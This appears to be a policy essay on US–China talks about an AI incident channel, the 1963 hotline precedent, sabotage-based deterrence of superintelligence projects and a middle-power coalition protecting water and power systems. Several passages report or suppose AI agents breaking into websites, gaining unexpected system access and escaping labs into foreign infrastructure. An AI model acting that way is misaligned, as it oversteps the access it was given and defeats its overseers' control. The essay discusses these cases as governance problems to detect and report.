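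The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until the spring of 2026, when Mythos Preview alarmed both governments. The two countries held their first dialogue under the new arrangement in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, along with a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

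China announced the same things a day later in almost the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The main difference is that the American text calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, President Trump's preferred name for it. This difference is mostly harmless. A more serious problem is that the American text does not specify which agencies will run the channel or which incidents they should report, as Arab 48 noted.

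VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* presents several ideas about what should trigger a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to choose serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would work better for infrastructure because a warning could arrive before the hospital shut down, but it would also produce far more notices.

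Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic laws requiring companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, US officials might learn from Beijing that an American model had escaped.

Without a working channel, each side has to guess the other's intentions. After OpenAI's agents broke into several websites, including an Australian government data portal, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him and the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash.

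Chinese officials seem to have similar questions. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a commentator close to Chinese state television, lists topics that people involved in the talks expected to come up in November. The two sides would agree on grades of risk, then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The last item goes further than anything the US government has said in public.

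### What happened in November

Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he aims to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

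After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should ensure "AI remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the pledge. The pledge also does not concern most attacks on waterworks, which a human can order as easily as a machine can.

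The dialogue was a separate meeting, which both sides had confirmed for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. On 24 November, a commentary by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as due that month. By 4 December, there seemed to be no public report of the meeting and no announced result from either government. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. Either way, a foreign grid operator had no more protection in early December than in September.

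The channel also depends on parts of the US-China relationship that have little to do with AI. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and in early December they were quarrelling over Chinese rules for foreign companies, according to Sky News Arabia. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent argued an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials who saw a trap in 2024 will see similar grounds for suspicion here.

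Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September results may already be close to the most that relations allow. He may be right about regulation, but setting up a crisis line takes less goodwill than agreeing on a treaty.

### What the 1963 hotline did

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, and it opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages left less room for misunderstanding and gave leaders time to think. Each side wrote in its own language.

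The agreement required very little trust. Neither country had to disarm or admit inspectors. Each supplied the other with printers for its own alphabet, and both used a commercially available encoding machine, so neither had to reveal its secret methods. Operators sent test messages around the clock so they would notice quickly if the line failed.

In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American spy ship, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

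An AI incident channel could do the same job when a model escapes from an American laboratory into a Chinese power company's systems. An American official would state when the model got out, which systems it had reached and what the laboratory was doing to stop it. Chinese engineers could compare this account with their own records, although they might suspect it was cover for a real attack. A developer's promise to preserve its records would help, because a later check could expose a lie.

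Both superpowers wanted to avoid a war by mistake, and that shared interest was enough to sustain the hotline. It did not end the arms race or stop either side from spying, and its founders did not expect it to. Hotlines between the United States and China have been less reliable. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China declined. The two countries also agreed in 2015 on a hotline for cybercrime disputes, but it did not prevent years of accusations over Volt Typhoon.

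### What Washington rejects and Beijing proposes

The United States objects to a world body partly on grounds of authority. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. VOA reported that at the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but also said that "we have to watch it". He is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants the United States to keep its lead.

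These objections are strong against an authority that could stop an American company from releasing a model. They hardly apply to an incident register or a service that warns waterworks. Both would give American operators information without taking any decisions away from Washington. The United States helped found the Financial Stability Board, which also cannot give it orders.

Washington's own answer is an accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies set deadlines. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January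 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and a committee of independent directors should meet to review compliance.

One of the controls is meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", as happened at Hugging Face. If the companies meet the deadlines, an international body could build on the resulting written standards and auditors' findings. But the published milestones don't require anyone to send findings abroad, and a company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty.

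The November 2026 elections may put more pressure on the companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress and have promised many investigations. But they will hold only 56 seats in the Senate, and a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 if all attend. American membership is therefore much more realistic under an arrangement without a treaty.

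China, by contrast, says it wants global institutions. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. Both plans stress equal rights to develop AI, help for poorer countries and a central role for the UN. China and the Netherlands have also issued a joint statement supporting a UN role in governing military AI, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad.

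Many developing countries want what these plans offer, and a body that ignored those countries would seem to serve only rich ones. The plans also suit China, which has broad support in the General Assembly and would like to weaken American export controls. The plans focus much more on sharing technology than on letting foreigners check Chinese laboratories. The body's designers could test the offer by asking for a small, concrete step, such as reports of flaws in Chinese-made pump controllers that foreign waterworks use.

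### Whether threats of sabotage would protect the grid

Some strategists think that rivalry could itself restrain the most dangerous projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from the premise that a state with AI far beyond human ability could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. They argue that rivals could not accept either outcome, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Rivals could probably do this, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. Every government would know this, so none would make an all-out attempt to build such AI.

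The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The threats start with spying and secretly corrupting a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or nearby power plants, and end with missiles. The paper recommends that states make these steps clear to one another and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would harm fewer people.

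Governments might plausibly think this way, but it is a seriously flawed way to protect critical infrastructure. The power plant that supplies a data centre may also supply a hospital, so attacking the plant to slow down a program running in the data centre could break the 2015 UN norm.

It might not even slow the program much. Suppose that a developer saves its model every hour during training and that attackers cut the power for a day:

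- time lost = 24 hours without power + at most 1 hour of repeated work = 25 hours
- a training run of 100 days = 2,400 hours
- delay = 25 / 2,400, or about 1 per cent

To delay the project by three months, the attackers would have to keep the power off for most of that time or destroy equipment that takes as long to replace. Few hospitals and waterworks could run on generators for more than a few days. Sabotage inside the data centre, such as damage to its cooling system, would cause a longer delay without cutting off their power.

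States would also have to prepare the threat in advance by keeping hidden access to each other's networks and saving undisclosed flaws in industrial controls, as Volt Typhoon allegedly did. Criminals could find the same flaws. A victim would have trouble telling an intruder preparing to stop an AI project from one preparing for war.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Analysts at RAND have doubted that governments would agree on when a rival's AI project had become intolerable, or could be sure of stopping it. A government that overestimated a rival's progress might attack a harmless project. The threat of such attacks would not deter a criminal with an open-weight model or stop a model that escaped by accident.

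Without settling whether such deterrence exists, a body for infrastructure can ask governments to promise not to interfere with public power and water, whatever they do about each other's AI projects. Data centres with their own power stations would make that promise easier to keep, but would also be clearer targets.

### The UN, a club or a bargain between two powers

An institution's designers can try to bring in all states through the UN, start with a group of willing states, or wait for the United States and China to reach an agreement that others can join.

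| Route | What it could start soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All states, through the UN | Contacts and warnings in nearly every country | Where decisions need consensus, any state can block them |
| A club of willing states | An incident register, shared warnings and money for repairs | The strongest models belong to companies outside its control |
| A US–China bargain | Notice of accidents that could look like attacks | Other countries have no say, and the talks depend on trade relations |

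The Finnish and Norwegian declaration shows how hard it is to bring even friendly states together. France, Italy, Poland and Britain were missing from the first list of signatories, although Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, supported the text, according to DCNews. Their absence doesn't prove that they disagree with it. France published its own Paris Call seven weeks later, which Finland and Norway signed. Britain may have been cautious because its AI Security Institute depends on access to unreleased American models, and that access was in doubt that month.

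The case for a coalition of middle powers is that without one they would have to accept whatever the two largest powers decide. Carney made the general argument at Davos in January 2026, urging such countries to act together. They have some assets. The Netherlands has the chip-equipment maker ASML, and the Dutch foreign minister has rejected an American bill that would restrict sales of such equipment to China, El Balad reports. Britain has the best-known AI testing institute, and the European Union has a market that no large company wants to lose.

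For infrastructure, these countries have a better asset that gets less attention. They are home to companies that make many of the world's industrial controls, such as Siemens in Germany, Schneider Electric in France, ABB in Switzerland, Danfoss in Denmark and Yokogawa in Japan. Without permission from Washington or Beijing, a coalition could require such companies to list the components in their products, keep patching old controllers for longer and warn foreign customers of flaws at the same time as domestic ones. Since September 2026, the European Union has required makers of connected products to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.

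A coalition would be much weaker at testing frontier models. If Washington told American companies not to share a new model, the members could test only older and open-weight ones. They might change a company's mind by threatening to close their markets to it, but the United States might respond with tariffs. The coalition should therefore begin with equipment and incidents, and treat access to unreleased models as a bonus.

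Russia and China could take part without becoming full members. Any state could receive warnings once a patch is out, since people in rival countries deserve clean water too, and an infected machine there can attack machines elsewhere. If China wanted to exchange incident reports but not test results, it could join only the register.

It would be a mistake for other states to wait for a bargain between the United States and China, although a good one would be worth more than anything they can arrange themselves. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia. The UN has scheduled a plenary for 15 December, the day the summit ends. A coalition could use the plenary to offer every government a place in the warning service and ask each to name the person who will answer the telephone.

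### When a state is a member only in name

The UN's test messages are the simplest way to check whether a contact will respond. A contact who does not answer a routine test will probably not answer during an attack. A better test would ask the contact to reach a particular waterworks and report back within an hour, because a foreign ministry may reply promptly but not know whom to call.

Two other clues are whether a member has passed the law requiring its companies to report escaped models, and whom it sends as delegates. A delegation of only diplomats can negotiate wording for years without including anyone who knows how the country's hospitals get their software patches.

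Silence is harder to interpret, because a member that hides incidents looks the same as one that has none. The body could compare each member's reports with what its neighbours and the makers of its equipment have seen. If attackers used the same flaw in nine countries and a tenth with the same machines reported nothing, the body should ask why. It should also question repeated denials. An innocent government may well deny an accusation, but it can also offer records or let a technical team examine the machines the attackers used.

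The worst case is a member whose own forces are found to have hacked another member's water system. Expelling the offender would satisfy the victim but would also cut off the offender's hospitals from warnings. The body could instead withhold information about unpatched flaws, keep sending the offender public warnings, and state in advance what it must do to regain full access. Since identifying the attacker may take years, members should agree at the start whether a majority can impose that restriction on strong technical evidence. The accused state should not have a vote.
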